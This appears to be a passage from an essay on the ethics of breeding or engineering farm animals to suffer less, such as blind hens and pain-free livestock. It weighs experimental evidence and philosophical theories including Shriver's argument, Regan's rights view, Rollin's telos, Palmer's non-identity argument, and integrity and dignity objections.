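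Egg numbers are weak evidence of welfare in any hen, and especially in blind ones, because blindness itself can affect laying. Canadian Poultry's *Insight into Light and Reproduction* describes work on another blind strain by Bedecarrats, a researcher at the University of Guelph. Blue-green light acting through the retina normally holds back laying, so birds without a retina start to lay earlier, even when the days don't get longer. The *rc* hens also laid their first eggs a few days before the sighted hens, so some of their extra output may reflect a change in how their bodies respond to light rather than better welfare.

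The experiment also started too late to count any chicks that failed to learn to find feed, because blind hens have already learned this by 20 weeks.

### Trouble in the first weeks

Collins and colleagues studied 24 blind and 24 sighted chicks from the same parents, keeping them from hatch in pens of six. The blind chicks had a different mutation, *beg*, which also causes blindness from hatch. For the first two weeks, the researchers took care that the blind chicks could find food and water. At six weeks, they filmed each pen for three separate hours and recorded what every bird was doing at five-minute intervals.

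| Behaviour | Blind chicks (% of observations) | Sighted chicks (% of observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pecking or scratching at the surroundings | 12.0 | 34.7 |
| Sitting | 30.1 | 21.6 |
| Preening | 19.2 | 9.2 |
| Walking or running | 15.8 | 8.1 |
| Feeding | 9.0 | 13.7 |
| Abnormal movements | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The differences in walking and feeding could be due to chance, but the others are unlikely to be. The abnormal movements were walking in circles, pecking at the air and "star gazing", in which a chick turns its head to the ceiling and moves it from side to side. Extra preening can be a sign of frustration in poultry. Blind chicks often bumped into the walls, the feeders and each other. They also stayed further apart, on average 43 centimetres from their nearest neighbour compared with 28 for sighted chicks, and were less likely to do the same thing at the same time. The two groups weighed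 the same at hatch, but by six weeks the blind chicks were about 7% lighter.

Blind chicks made far fewer distress calls than sighted chicks when a solid partition separated them from their penmates. The researchers put each chick by itself for two minutes, with its penmates behind either wire mesh or a solid wooden partition. At about four weeks of age, sighted chicks peeped around 4 times with the mesh and 112 times with the partition, while blind chicks peeped about 7 and 13 times. Collins and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the blind chicks were hardly aware of their companions. If so, separation didn't distress them because they had been getting little from company before it.

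*Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch* (Hocking, Haldane and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up by the same group, compared *beg* chickens and sighted White Leghorns with a third line, *rdd*, which hatches sighted and goes blind before adulthood. Both blind lines had difficulty finding or eating food in the first week. The *rdd* birds moved normally as chicks, but as adults they too circled, star-gazed and pecked at the air, so total blindness seems to cause these movements at whatever age it begins.

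Sandøe and colleagues, who summarised the data before publication, report that sighted adult hens spent 21.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 8.2% for hens blind from hatch and 13.6% for those that went blind later. Chickens explore and forage by pecking at the ground, and blind hens evidently still want to do some of it. Sandøe and colleagues cautiously suggest that the blind birds may be missing a pleasure rather than suffering.

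The deaths in the follow-up are harder to dismiss, since nearly 30% of the *beg* chicks died, compared with 4% of the sighted controls. In the earlier experiment, five blind chicks died at five or six days old, but all were in one pen, and the difference in mortality between blind and sighted chicks was not statistically significant.

Blindness may not have to be so lethal. *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026) also studies the *rc* line, using four groups of 45 blind chicks and four of 45 sighted ones. It reports that blindness had no effect on body weight up to 70 days, and that the blind chicks quickly learned where the feed and water were by walking in circles. Collins and colleagues had counted this circling as abnormal, so studies can differ on whether it is a symptom or exploration. The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens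 Perform Better* (2007) reports that the Guelph birds needed drinking cups instead of the usual nipple drinkers, and adapted better when they had sighted birds to follow. A careful keeper could probably save many blind chicks, but a commercial flock would have thousands of chicks and few keepers. It would also have no sighted birds to follow unless the farmer added sighted hens, whose pecking was the reason for using blind ones.

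### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different mutations and birds of different ages, but Sandøe and colleagues point to the sighted hens to explain the different results. In the 1985 experiment, the sighted hens pecked, pulled feathers and cannibalised one another at a high rate. They were probably very stressed, so almost any hen that escaped this would have seemed well off by comparison. The sighted birds in the later experiments did not have these problems, so the comparison showed the harms of blindness without the benefit.

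The same criticism applies in reverse to the later work. In the pens filmed by Collins and colleagues, feather pecking, aggressive pecking, chasing, dust-bathing and a few other activities made up about 2% of what the sighted chicks did, so blindness could have prevented very little pecking. The chicks also had at least 2,500 square centimetres each, more than Ali's full-grown hens had at either density. Collins and colleagues accept that blindness may be "the lesser of two evils" in some production systems, but Sandøe and colleagues consider it implausible that blind hens would fare better than sighted ones in modern egg production. That may well be right, but neither of the later experiments tested it, because neither compared blind hens with sighted hens who were being badly pecked.

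Even with the right controls, the answer would depend on what the researchers measured. Blind hens do better on feather damage and egg numbers, while sighted hens do better on early survival, growth and social contact. There is no agreed way to weigh a bare back in an adult hen against the death of a chick at five days old. Philosophers who use blind hens as a test case usually stipulate that the birds are better off, but no experiment has established this.

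Fear is also hard to measure in these animals. The 2026 study used a standard test in which the experimenter holds a bird on its back for fifteen seconds and lets go. Frightened birds tend to stay frozen for longer. Blind chickens were harder to make freeze and on the whole got up sooner, which suggests that handling frightened them less. But by 70 days only the blind males still got up sooner, and egg farms keep females. The *rc* mutation also disrupts cGMP, a messenger molecule used by brain cells as well as by the eye, and according to the study this may suppress freezing directly. A blind bird could therefore be as frightened as any other and not freeze. Similarly, the mice without P311 may have failed to avoid a painful place because they did not remember it.

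### Breeding hens that don't kill each other

Blinding hens is an indirect way to stop them from pecking each other. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried to breed out the pecking without impairing the hens' senses.

Ordinary breeding handles this badly, because a hen's survival depends partly on the genes of the hens around her. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the theory. Suppose hens live in cages of *n* birds. A hen's genes affect her own survival once, and also affect the survival of each of her *n* − 1 cagemates. Her total value to a breeder who wants more hens to survive is

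$$A_D + (n-1)A_S$$

where $A_D$ is the inherited effect on her own survival and $A_S$ is the inherited effect on each cagemate's. Take an invented example with twelve hens to a cage. A bully's genes raise her own chance of surviving the year by five percentage points and lower that of each of the other eleven by one point. Her total value is 5 − 11 = −6. A breeder who picks the best individual survivors will tend to pick her, and the next generation will be worse.

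Muir therefore selected whole families. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes the experiment, which began in 1982. Each family lived together in one cage, and Muir kept or rejected it as a group. The hens had untrimmed beaks. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the improvement by the third. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, largely because more hens survived to lay. The researchers didn't have to watch for bullies, and Muir told The Western Producer, a Canadian farming newspaper, that they "don't even look at" the hens' behaviour, because hens that are nice to each other lay more eggs.

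The unselected control hens in this experiment were caged alone, and 9.1% of them died. Comparison with that rate suggests that the selected hens had almost stopped killing each other. But it doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in group cages by the sixth generation, so better management could explain part of the fall from 68%.

A later trial filled the gap by keeping three stocks of hens in both single cages and cages of twelve. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports that by 58 weeks of age, mortality in the twelve-hen cages was 20% for the selected hens, 54% for the unselected line they came from, and 89% for a commercial line that had gone through about twenty more years of selection for output in single cages. The drop from 54% to 20% is the fairest estimate of what Muir's selection achieved,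 and it is still very large, though smaller than the famous one. The 89% shows how badly selection on individuals can go wrong. It isn't a commercial death rate, because farmers trim beaks and dim the lights, and this trial did neither. The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single cages, so a breeder who tested birds only there would have picked the worst line for group housing.

The selected line became known as the "Kinder Gentler Bird", which is only partly accurate. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, found that the selected hens fought less in their home cages than the unselected line did, but the two lines mostly behaved alike in tests of fear and frustration. When the researchers paired birds for contests, the selected hens were no gentler than the unselected ones, and the selected males were more aggressive. Muir and colleagues also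 report that fewer of the selected birds died in hot conditions, which has no obvious connection to pecking. The selected hens were better at living in a crowded cage, but there is little sign that they were calmer in general.

The method has been slow to solve the problem on farms. Commercial layers are usually crosses between separate lines, and in one test a cross between the selected hens and a commercial line was about as aggressive as the commercial birds and about as likely to die. Both parent lines would probably need the same selection. According to *Review of rearing-related factors affecting the welfare of laying hens*, breeding companies apparently select against feather-pecking and cannibalism but don't publish the details. Pecking remains a problem in flocks with untrimmed beaks, and *Effects of low crude protein and high-fiber diets on production performance* notes that toe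 pecking seems to be increasing in countries that don't trim beaks.

### Choosing a measure and a comparison

Muir's hens are the best evidence that changing an animal can make her life in the same cage less bad. Being pecked to death is terrible on any view of welfare, and far fewer of these hens died that way. They also weaken the case for blind hens, because breeders can greatly reduce lethal pecking without making the birds blind.

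But survival doesn't show how the living hens felt, and their behaviour can be misleading too. Muir and colleagues cite a comparison between a docile strain of hens and a flighty one, which panicked when disturbed. The flighty birds' heart rates returned to normal sooner, which suggests that the docile birds may have been too frightened to move. A breeder who selected for hens that sit still could end up with more frightened birds while believing their welfare had improved.

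An altered animal can also stop doing something but still want to do it. Muir and colleagues consider breeding hens that don't dust-bathe, to suit cages without dust. Such a hen might still have the urge to bathe but need a stronger trigger to act on it. Even without the urge, she would still have parasites, which dust-bathing helps control. To find out whether she was better off, an experimenter would have to test for frustration and count mites, as well as watch whether she bathed. Muir and colleagues also warn that a hen's ability to cope better doesn't justify keeping her in worse conditions.

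A trial inside one kind of cage also can't show how hens would have fared elsewhere. *Flock Factors Correlated with Elevated Mortality in Non-Beak Trimmed Aviary-Housed Layers* covers 39 Norwegian flocks kept in aviaries, which are barns with several tiers for the birds to move between. These hens had whole beaks too, and their average mortality was 3.0%, while other studies had reported between 5.4% and 11.8%. The Norwegian flocks were fairly small and came from different stock, possibly including lines already bred to peck less, so the figure can't be compared directly with Muir's 20%. But it does show that hens with whole beaks can have low death rates outside cages. Their plumage was in relatively poor condition, though, so the flocks did well judged by deaths but less well judged by feathers.

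## Why do the main theories of animal ethics permit it?

Philosophers who debate disenhancement usually suppose that the altered animals suffer less than ordinary animals would in the same barn. If they do, most leading theories of animal ethics either support the change or give no special reason to object to it, even theories that imply the farm itself is wrong. But nearly all the arguments depend on the assumption that the farm will stay open.

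### Shriver's argument

Shriver proposed livestock without affective pain because an earlier remedy had fallen short. In 1975 the philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* that people should stop eating meat from factory farms because the animals suffer so much. By 2007 the average American was eating 222 pounds of meat a year, up from 190 in 1975, and there were more Americans. Shriver's argument, slightly condensed, is:

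1. We should prevent unnecessary suffering when we can.
2. Factory farming causes a great deal of it.
3. Replacing today's farm animals with animals that lack affective pain would reduce the suffering.
4. Too few people will turn vegetarian to end it.
5. People would eat engineered animals if that freed them from responsibility for suffering and cost them little.
6. Producers can supply such animals without burdening people much.
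7. Given premises 2 to 6, the replacement would prevent unnecessary suffering.

From 1 and 7, Shriver concludes that we ought to make the replacement.

The first premise is moral. The second is partly empirical, though anyone who thinks that pigs and hens can suffer is unlikely to dispute it. Shriver says that premises 3 to 6 are empirical and that any of them could be false, so he offers the argument as a reason to investigate them, not as conclusive.

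Premise 3 depends on the mouse experiments, so it is far from secure. Shriver bases premise 5 mostly on commercial incentives. A breeder pays for a genetic change once and the animals then pass it on, so big meat companies would have little reason to resist, and some might advertise "pain-free" meat. Premise 6 could fail because bruises spoil meat, and animals that don't mind pain may bruise themselves more. But stress also spoils meat, so the altered animals might be more profitable.

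Premise 4 introduces the assumption that farms will continue, but it mentions only vegetarianism. None of the premises rules out preventing the same suffering with better housing. In a footnote, Shriver discusses a Californian vote to give hens more space and wonders how many shoppers would pay extra while cheaper eggs are on sale. The argument therefore shows only that replacing the animals is better than leaving things as they are. To reach "we ought to replace them", it also needs the premise that nothing better is achievable. Shriver would prefer people to give up factory-farmed meat, and would also prefer cultured meat, which would remove any doubt about whether something was suffering.

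Shriver also wants to persuade people who, unlike Singer, are not utilitarians. He cites John Rawls, a critic of utilitarianism, who thought that any ethical doctrine worth considering gives some weight to consequences. If Rawls is right, reducing suffering is a reason to alter the animals on every serious theory, and the theories differ over whether anything outweighs it.

### Pleasure and suffering

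Hedonistic utilitarianism permits engineering farm animals not to suffer because it holds that the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. Shriver and McConnachie say that for altered animals to be preferable to the present ones, they must suffer less, and the change must not do enough other harm, or destroy enough good, to cancel the gain.

The obvious worry about the second condition is that an animal that can't feel pain might not feel pleasure either. Shriver and McConnachie answer that people born unable to feel pain enjoy things normally, while people with anhedonia, who can't feel pleasure, can certainly suffer. This is good evidence that either capacity can exist without the other, but it doesn't resolve the worry for every kind of disenhancement. Blind hens may not get the pleasure of pecking at the ground, and a microcephalic lump would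 feel no pleasure at all. A hedonist would score the lump's existence at zero, which is better than a miserable chicken's life and worse than a contented one's.

Other welfare-only views add up welfare differently. Sandøe and colleagues mention some that require a minimum level of welfare for every animal in human care, and others that give extra weight to the worst-off. Neither kind changes the conclusion much, since the animals in question are among the worst-off and many presumably fall below any decent minimum.

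### Violating rights with or without suffering

The American philosopher Tom Regan developed his theory of animal rights in opposition to this kind of adding up. He held that any "subject of a life", a category that includes at least adult mammals, has value of its own and a right not to be harmed for the benefit of others. Raising such animals for meat violates that right, however comfortable they are.

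Shriver accepts that engineering the animals wouldn't make eating them any more defensible on this theory. But he argues that if people are going to keep eating meat, the animals' rights will be violated either way, so even a believer in rights should prefer that the animals not suffer.

Shriver and McConnachie try to derive this preference from Regan's theory, using his worse-off principle. It applies when we must override the rights of one of two groups. If overriding the first group's rights would leave some of its members worse off than anyone in the second group would be under any other option, we should override the second group's rights. Let the first group be ordinary pigs and the second be pigs engineered to suffer less. Regan regards death as the greatest harm, but both groups go to slaughter, so Shriver and McConnachie treat that harm as equal. The ordinary pigs suffer more while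 they live, so if we must farm one group, it should be the engineered pigs.

The deaths may not be equally harmful, however. Regan measured the harm of death by the satisfactions it takes away, and slaughter may take more from a pig that was enjoying her life. Shriver and McConnachie could reply that a pig confined for life has few satisfactions ahead of her in either case.

A bigger difficulty is that the principle applies only when somebody's rights have to give way. Farmers aren't in that position, because they could stop farming. Shriver and McConnachie themselves call this an "imagined forced choice". The choice is more realistic for a campaigner or an official who has no power to close the farms. Someone who can't stop an unjust war can still press for better treatment of the prisoners without endorsing the war. *Philosophical ethics and the improvement of farmed animal lives* similarly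 argues that nobody has shown that not wanting to eat animals excuses vegetarians from thinking about the ones still on farms.

Regan's theory also forbids using animals merely as a means to develop the new breed. Shriver and McConnachie note that the genetic change happens in embryos too young to feel anything, and that researchers could largely avoid deliberately harming animals. Avoiding such harm would be hard under Shriver's original proposal. Researchers had to inject the mice without P311 with formalin to find out whether they minded pain, and someone would have to do something similar to pigs.

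### "Telos is not sacred"

Rollin might seem more likely to object, because he made telos a central idea in the ethics of farming. He took the word from Aristotle and used it to mean an animal's nature, "the pig-ness of a pig", according to a workshop talk summarised in the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Exploring the Moral and Ethical Aspects of Genetically Engineered and Cloned Animals*. Pigs in natural conditions travel up to a mile a day looking for food, so a farm where a sow can't turn round violates her telos.

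But Rollin thought it was a logical error to conclude that nobody may change an animal's telos. A hen's need to nest matters to her, so whoever keeps her should let her nest. That doesn't mean breeders must keep producing hens with that need. In a 1995 book quoted by Sandøe and colleagues, he wrote that "telos is not sacred", but that the interests that follow from it are. Since telos consists of needs and interests, changing it gives the new animals different interests, which the farmer has to respect instead. At the workshop, Rollin imagined finding the genes behind the nesting drive and using them to breed a hen that was content to nest in a cage. He saw nothing wrong with this, because it would prevent suffering and make the hen happy.

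Thompson, in *Research ethics for animal biotechnology*, finds two principles in a 1986 paper by Rollin. The first, conservation of welfare, is that engineering should leave animals no worse off. The second is that people should use biotechnology to make animals less likely to suffer in the settings where they will live. Hardly anyone objects to the second principle when it means improving animals' health, but it is very controversial when it means making them less able to feel the suffering that people inflict on them.

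The first principle does rule some things out, and Rollin's example was the Beltsville pigs, which scientists engineered with a human growth hormone gene. The pigs grew faster and leaner but also had stomach ulcers, lameness, and heart and joint disease. Rollin said that genetic engineers accepted his principle when he put it to them, while biomedical researchers rejected it because they make animals ill on purpose to study human diseases. Shriver's 2020 rewording of the principle exempts research. Even so, Shriver and McConnachie point out that it is stricter than the current rules for ordinary selective breeding.

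It is less clear whether Rollin's theory supports Shriver's proposal. *Applying New Breeding Technologies to Increase Animal Welfare* interprets Rollin as holding that an unmet need is bad for an animal in itself, even if the animal doesn't feel bad. A pig alone in a small pen would be badly off even if a gene edit had removed all her distress. On this reading, a breeder could remove her need to root and roam, but would achieve little by removing only her frustration. For the same reason, a hen born with a blunt beak would be hardly better off than one whose beak was trimmed if she still wanted to peck in ways that require a sharp beak.

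Other remarks by Rollin don't easily fit this reading. His principle measures how well off the animals are "in terms of suffering", and he told the workshop that it might be wise to develop brainless animals that couldn't suffer. It seems safest to say that Rollin clearly allowed breeders to remove needs, but that his writings are inconsistent about removing only the feelings.

In either case, Rollin's permission is conditional. According to *Applying New Breeding Technologies to Increase Animal Welfare*, he thought we ought to change the animals unless their living conditions can and will improve. When a workshop participant asked how to choose between changing the animals and improving their conditions, he quoted the maxim "Don't lower the river, raise the bridge" and suggested that going back to gentler farming might be easier and wiser.

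### Wants that nobody can frustrate

A preference-satisfaction view measures welfare by whether an animal gets what she wants. Sandøe and colleagues suspect it may be even more permissive than hedonism. A hedonist counts it as a loss if a hen never has the pleasure of dust-bathing, but if she has no wish to bathe, not bathing leaves none of her preferences unsatisfied.

On a preference view, there is a loss if satisfying a want adds something good to a life, but not if it only prevents something bad. The scores below are invented and cover only a hen's wish to bathe in dust.

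| Hen's situation | If satisfied wants add value | If only frustration counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to bathe, has no dust | −1 | −1 |
| Wants to bathe, has dust | +1 | 0 |
| Has no wish to bathe | 0 | 0 |

If satisfied wants add value, removing a hen's wish to dust-bathe is better than leaving her with the wish in a bare cage, but it is a poor substitute for giving her dust. This view therefore supports removing the wish only if the farmer won't provide dust. If only frustrated wants matter, removing the wish is as good as providing dust, even on a farm that could easily afford it. This second view gives the only argument for disenhancement that doesn't assume farms will stay as they are. That may be a reason to distrust it, because it implies that a creature with no wants would be as well off as one with many wants and a wonderful life.

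Douglas Adams imagined a more extreme case in his 1980 comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A large, cow-like animal comes to the diners' table and recommends parts of its own body. Its breeders wanted an animal that would wish to be eaten and could say so. Arthur Dent, a human, is horrified, and he orders a salad even after another diner asks whether he would rather eat an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

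If satisfied wants add value, eating the animal does it some good, and ordering the salad instead frustrates its wish to be eaten. A defender of the preference view could object that the animal presumably wants other things too, such as grass and company, which it can't have once it's dead. But Adams's animal could have been bred to want nothing else as much. A hedonist has stronger grounds to object, because a dead animal can't enjoy having got its wish and loses any pleasures it would have had.

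The animal's wish seems suspicious mainly because the people who benefit from it put it there. *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation (2022)* grants that a practical approach to animal welfare might go as far as Rollin's, but argues that Rollin leaves out some important harms. Philosophers often make a similar complaint about people who have learned to want very little because they expect to get little. One response is to count only the wants that someone would keep after informed reflection. But Adams's animal would probably pass that test, since it is articulate and has evidently thought about the matter, and the test can't be applied to a hen.

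It is hard to see why Rollin's hen, which wants to nest in a cage, should be worse off than a hen that doesn't want to nest anywhere. A rule that breeders may remove wants but not add convenient new ones would rule out Adams's animal and allow a hen with no urge to bathe, but it would also rule out Rollin's hen.

### Chicken A and Chicken B

Clare Palmer, a philosopher who later worked on the blind-hen paper with Sandøe and colleagues, argued in 2011 that an alteration can be neither good nor bad for most bred animals that have it. Both sides so far have assumed that it could be either.

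The argument applies the non-identity problem, which philosophers usually introduce with a human example. A woman has a temporary illness. If she conceives now, her child will probably have a serious disability but still have a life worth living. If she waits three months, she can expect a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But a child conceived three months later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different child. If she doesn't wait, the child she has can't complain that waiting would have been better for him, because he would never have existed if she had waited.

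Palmer uses the example of a hen bred to be blind, Chicken A. If the breeder had used sighted stock, a different bird, Chicken B, would have hatched instead. In the ordinary sense, to harm someone is to make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and to benefit her is to make her better off. Breeding Chicken A blind neither harmed nor benefited her, because she could not have had any other life.

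This is awkward for critics who say that disenhancement deprives animals of something. Nobody took Chicken A's sight away, because she never had it and never could have. It is especially awkward for believers in animal rights, because when the breeder chose the parents, there was no chick whose rights the choice could violate. They can still object to how the farm treats Chicken A once she hatches, but they would object to the same treatment of Chicken B.

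Defenders have the same problem. They can't say that blindness spares Chicken A from being pecked as a sighted hen, because she was never going to be one. Sandøe and colleagues use Palmer's argument against rights theorists, yet in the same paper they say that successful disenhancement leaves animals better off and nobody worse off. The worse-off principle is also hard to apply, because it assumes two groups of animals whose rights are at stake, and whichever group the farm doesn't choose will never exist. Rollin's conservation of welfare still works as a rule, because it explicitly compares new animals with their parent stock. But he also said that breeding a bulldog that struggles to breathe hurts the individual dog, while Palmer's argument implies that it doesn't if the dog's life is worth living.

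That condition matters a great deal on factory farms. If Chicken A's life is so miserable that it isn't worth living, many philosophers would say that creating her was bad for her, even though she couldn't have had a better life. They would say the same of Chicken B if her life is that bad.

The argument also depends on how the alteration is made. A drug affects the living animal that takes it, and would benefit that animal if it worked. In *Palliative Farming*, Moen and Devolder (2022) propose investigating whether farmers could give suffering animals painkillers and sedatives in rising doses, as doctors do for dying patients, without worrying much about dependence. Chickens raised for meat typically live less than six weeks, so they would die before withdrawal became a problem.

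Gene editing is a harder case. Breeding from different parents produces a different chick, but editing an existing embryo arguably changes the chick it was going to become, and so could harm or benefit that chick. However, a commercial breeder would edit a few founders and then breed from them, and Palmer's argument would apply to nearly all of their descendants. It seems odd for the ethics to depend on this difference, since most people would see no moral difference between a flock edited as embryos and an equally contented flock descended from edited birds.

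On an impersonal view, one outcome can be better than another without being better for anyone in particular, which avoids the oddity. On an imaginary farm with 10,000 hens, where each life's score is its pleasure minus its suffering, ordinary hens might score −5 each and altered hens −2. The totals would be −50,000 and −20,000, so the altered flock would be better by 30,000, although no hen in it would be better off than she would otherwise have been.

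This is probably what most defenders mean by improving welfare. It suits utilitarians, who care about totals, much better than rights theorists, whose objections are about wrongs done to individuals. It also makes the number of animals important. Shriver's fifth premise is that people would eat engineered animals with a clearer conscience. If that led the farm to keep 30,000 altered hens instead of 10,000, the total would be −60,000, which is worse than before the hens were altered. And if the altered hens' lives were barely good, a view that adds up welfare would imply that we should produce as many of them as possible. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to develop the non-identity problem, called the human version of this the "repugnant conclusion".

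An impersonal view can also rank outcomes that include neither Chicken A nor Chicken B. A third bird, in a barn with room and litter, might have a better life than either. The view favours altered hens over ordinary ones only if that third outcome isn't available.

### Thompson's conundrum

Thompson's conundrum is that the main theories permit disenhancement, yet almost everyone finds it wrong and nobody seems to have a good argument for why it is. Shriver and McConnachie follow Thompson in dividing the critics into those who appeal to disgust, those who say the change harms animals in some overlooked way, and those who say it violates the integrity of the species. Thompson found all three objections unconvincing, and tentatively suggested that the fault might lie in the character of people who would disenhance animals. Palmer doubted this, because someone could pursue the research humbly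 and out of compassion.

The animal-welfare scientist John Webster draws the bolder conclusion that welfare isn't all that matters. Sandøe and colleagues set out the argument as follows. If only welfare matters, then any change that gives hens better lives is an improvement on current farming. Breeding blind hens would give them better lives, but it is not an improvement.

The experiments on blind hens showed that the second step is doubtful. Sandøe and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle the matter, because some other disenhancement might work. They object mainly to the third step, arguing that a moral claim needs more support than the fact that most people believe it. They also explain the common reaction in terms a utilitarian can accept, using R. M. Hare's distinction between everyday moral thinking and critical reflection. In everyday life it is sensible to recoil from breeding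 blind animals, because quick technical fixes for biological problems usually fail. On reflection, someone who knew that a particular fix worked, and that nothing better was available, would need a further reason to reject it.

The common reaction is also inconsistent. When a participant in the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology workshop pointed out that people have long bred bulldogs with breathing problems, Thompson agreed and had no good explanation. Shriver and McConnachie add that disgust can distort moral judgement. In one experiment, researchers hypnotised people to feel disgust at certain words, and those people then judged actions more harshly when the descriptions contained the words. This shows that disgust can affect moral judgements, but not that it is the main reason people object to blind hens. Utilitarians also rely on intuition, since people find it obvious that suffering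 is bad and don't derive that belief from anything else.

Sandøe and colleagues conclude that "the burden of argument" lies with those who object to disenhancement. If an alteration reduces suffering, anyone who blocks it on principle is accepting more suffering, and should be able to say what the principle is and why it matters more. This is reasonable, but defenders also have to show that the alteration works, which Sandøe and colleagues expect to be rare, and that it doesn't stand in the way of something better. Sandøe and colleagues also explicitly assume that commercial animal production will continue. An objector who rejects that assumption doesn't have to explain why integrity or dignity should outweigh suffering, because they may have a way to prevent the suffering without altering the animals.

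## Does an animal that cannot suffer lose anything of value?

Some opponents of disenhancement accept that it would reduce suffering but think the animal would still lose something. Several philosophers have suggested that it would lose its wholeness or dignity, which it could lose without noticing. Monsó and Hintze instead point to things that social animals already seek, such as company, and argue that an animal needs some unpleasant feelings to have them fully. Their argument is more convincing, although experiments support only part of it.

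### Integrity

Animal integrity means the wholeness of an animal and its capacities. *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals* (Bovenkerk, 2020) quotes a fuller definition by Rutgers and Heeger, which says an animal should be intact, keep the balance typical of its species, and be able to sustain itself in surroundings that suit the species. A dog with a docked tail isn't intact. A Belgian Blue cow that can't give birth naturally doesn't meet the last condition, even if she feels well.

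Philosophers use the concept of integrity, or wholeness, to explain why people might object to engineering animals even when suffering is not at issue. *Brave New Birds* (Bovenkerk, Brom and Van Den Bergh, 2002) asks readers to imagine eggs coming from "quasi-chickens", engineered lumps of living flesh that do nothing but lay. If making one is wrong, an obvious possible reason is that it destroys a chicken's integrity. The paper concludes that the concept can't do everything its supporters want, but has enough substance to make reasoned argument possible.

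Integrity can't be a purely biological standard. Bovenkerk points out that people object to docking a dog's tail for looks but not for medical reasons, though the dog loses its tail either way. Bovenkerk infers that integrity is a moral standard that depends mainly on the intention behind the act. This example doesn't help opponents of disenhancement much. A welfare-only view can explain people's reactions just as well, because the medical operation spares the dog something worse. And if intention matters most, a breeder who blinds hens to stop them from killing each other seems closer to the vet than to the owner who likes short tails. An opponent could answer that the vet didn't cause the dog's illness, whereas the egg industry chose to crowd the hens, but that is an objection to crowding and would apply to sighted hens too.

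It is also unclear which animal sets the standard. According to Bovenkerk, it is the species as it would appear in nature, rather than as people have adapted it to the farm. For a laying hen, that presumably means her wild ancestor, the jungle fowl, so every commercial hen already fell short of the standard long before anyone thought of blinding hens. Bovenkerk asks why the natural animal should be the ideal and finds no conclusive answer in ethical theory, but thinks the intuition is persistent enough to be a good reason to keep looking.

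Genetic changes raise a further problem, because a hen bred blind never had sight to lose. *Genetic Engineering and the Integrity of Animals* explains that people have extended the idea of integrity from the individual animal to its genome and species, partly in reaction to genetic engineering. This gives the objector something that breeding could violate, but a genome has no point of view and can't be worse off. Shriver and McConnachie add that no species has a fixed essence. Many individuals are outliers, and typical behaviour drifts over time and may disappear through natural selection. They find it hard to see how such an abstraction could outweigh an actual animal's suffering, and they seem to be right about this.

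A defender of integrity might reply that the concept only looks empty to people who think like laboratory scientists. Verhoog (2007), in *The tension between common sense and scientific perception of animals*, argues that scientific experiments exclude the values that matter in everyday dealings with animals. That may explain why no experiment will ever detect a loss of integrity, but it isn't evidence that such a loss occurs. Bovenkerk argues more modestly that integrity belongs to people's views of the good life, on which they disagree deeply, so it doesn't produce clear rules. But excluding all such views from public debate, Bovenkerk argues, would favour whoever is keenest to use the technology.

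### Dignity and the norms of a species

In *Beyond Welfare*, Gavrell Ortiz argues that respect for an animal's dignity gives us a reason not to stop her from developing functions that members of her species can normally perform, even if she would fare better without them. This reason is "defeasible", meaning that other reasons can outweigh it, so Gavrell Ortiz can hold that a hen's eyesight counts for something without holding that it matters more than sparing her from being pecked to death. The argument doesn't depend on the claims that removing a capacity always harms an animal's welfare or always violates her integrity, both of which Gavrell Ortiz rejects.

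In *Valuing Animals as They Are*, Abbate (2020) lists other acts that seem disrespectful even if the animal never feels worse for them, including dressing animals in ridiculous costumes, shaming dogs on the internet, and producing and eating knockout animals. Abbate calls these "dignitary wrongs". Most people similarly think it is wrong to mock an unconscious patient, even if she never finds out. But the patient would mind if she knew, whereas a dog would not mind a photograph that shamed him even if he saw it.

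Perfectionism could explain why losing a normal function is bad for an animal. This theory holds that a good life consists partly in exercising the important abilities of one's species, whether or not this feels good. Sandøe and colleagues give the example of a neutered cat. Reproducing is plainly in a cat's nature, so a perfectionist could say that the cat has lost something crucial, although it isn't aware of missing anything. People who neuter their cats evidently don't think this loss is a decisive reason against doing so. They may be wrong, or they may think the loss is real but worth accepting to avoid unwanted kittens. Sandøe and colleagues complain that people who appeal to integrity or telos against blind hens never defend their central assumption, that something can matter morally without mattering to the animal or to anyone else.

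Schultz-Bergin shares the intuition that disenhancement is wrong, but argues in *The Dignity of Diminished Animals* (2017) that dignity can't justify that intuition. The first problem is that the dignity objection doesn't apply to microcephalic lumps, which are among the most disturbing cases. This is plausibly because a lump with no mind can't have dignity. If so, the objection gets weaker as the engineer removes more of the animal's mind. In *No Pain, No Gain?* (2019), Devolder and Eggel, who want to disenhance research animals, mention a similar result for some views of harm. On those views, making an animal without consciousness is less objectionable than making one that merely suffers less, because making the unconscious animal is equivalent to not making an animal at all.

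The second problem, Schultz-Bergin argues from evolutionary biology, is that what is normal for a species is only a rule of thumb for judging welfare. For example, someone who hears that a hen is blind can reasonably guess that she is doing badly, because sight helps hens in most of the places where they live. But the guess is unreliable in a barn where sight mainly helps hens injure each other. Disenhancement is proposed for exactly such cases, in which Schultz-Bergin says the rule of thumb becomes a bias.

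This is a good explanation of why the common reaction could be mistaken. But it works only if species norms have no value of their own, which Gavrell Ortiz would deny. The rule of thumb also remains useful until somebody has measured how the altered animals fare. Schultz-Bergin hopes to defend the common reaction by appealing instead to the history of injustice towards animals.

### The choice between two animals

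Shriver and McConnachie try to show that valuing an animal's integrity or dignity has absurd implications. Suppose we must create one of two animals. One lacks some capacity but has a good life overall, and the other is intact but has more suffering than pleasure in its life. They argue that if being intact matters at all, it must sometimes justify creating the animal with the worse life.

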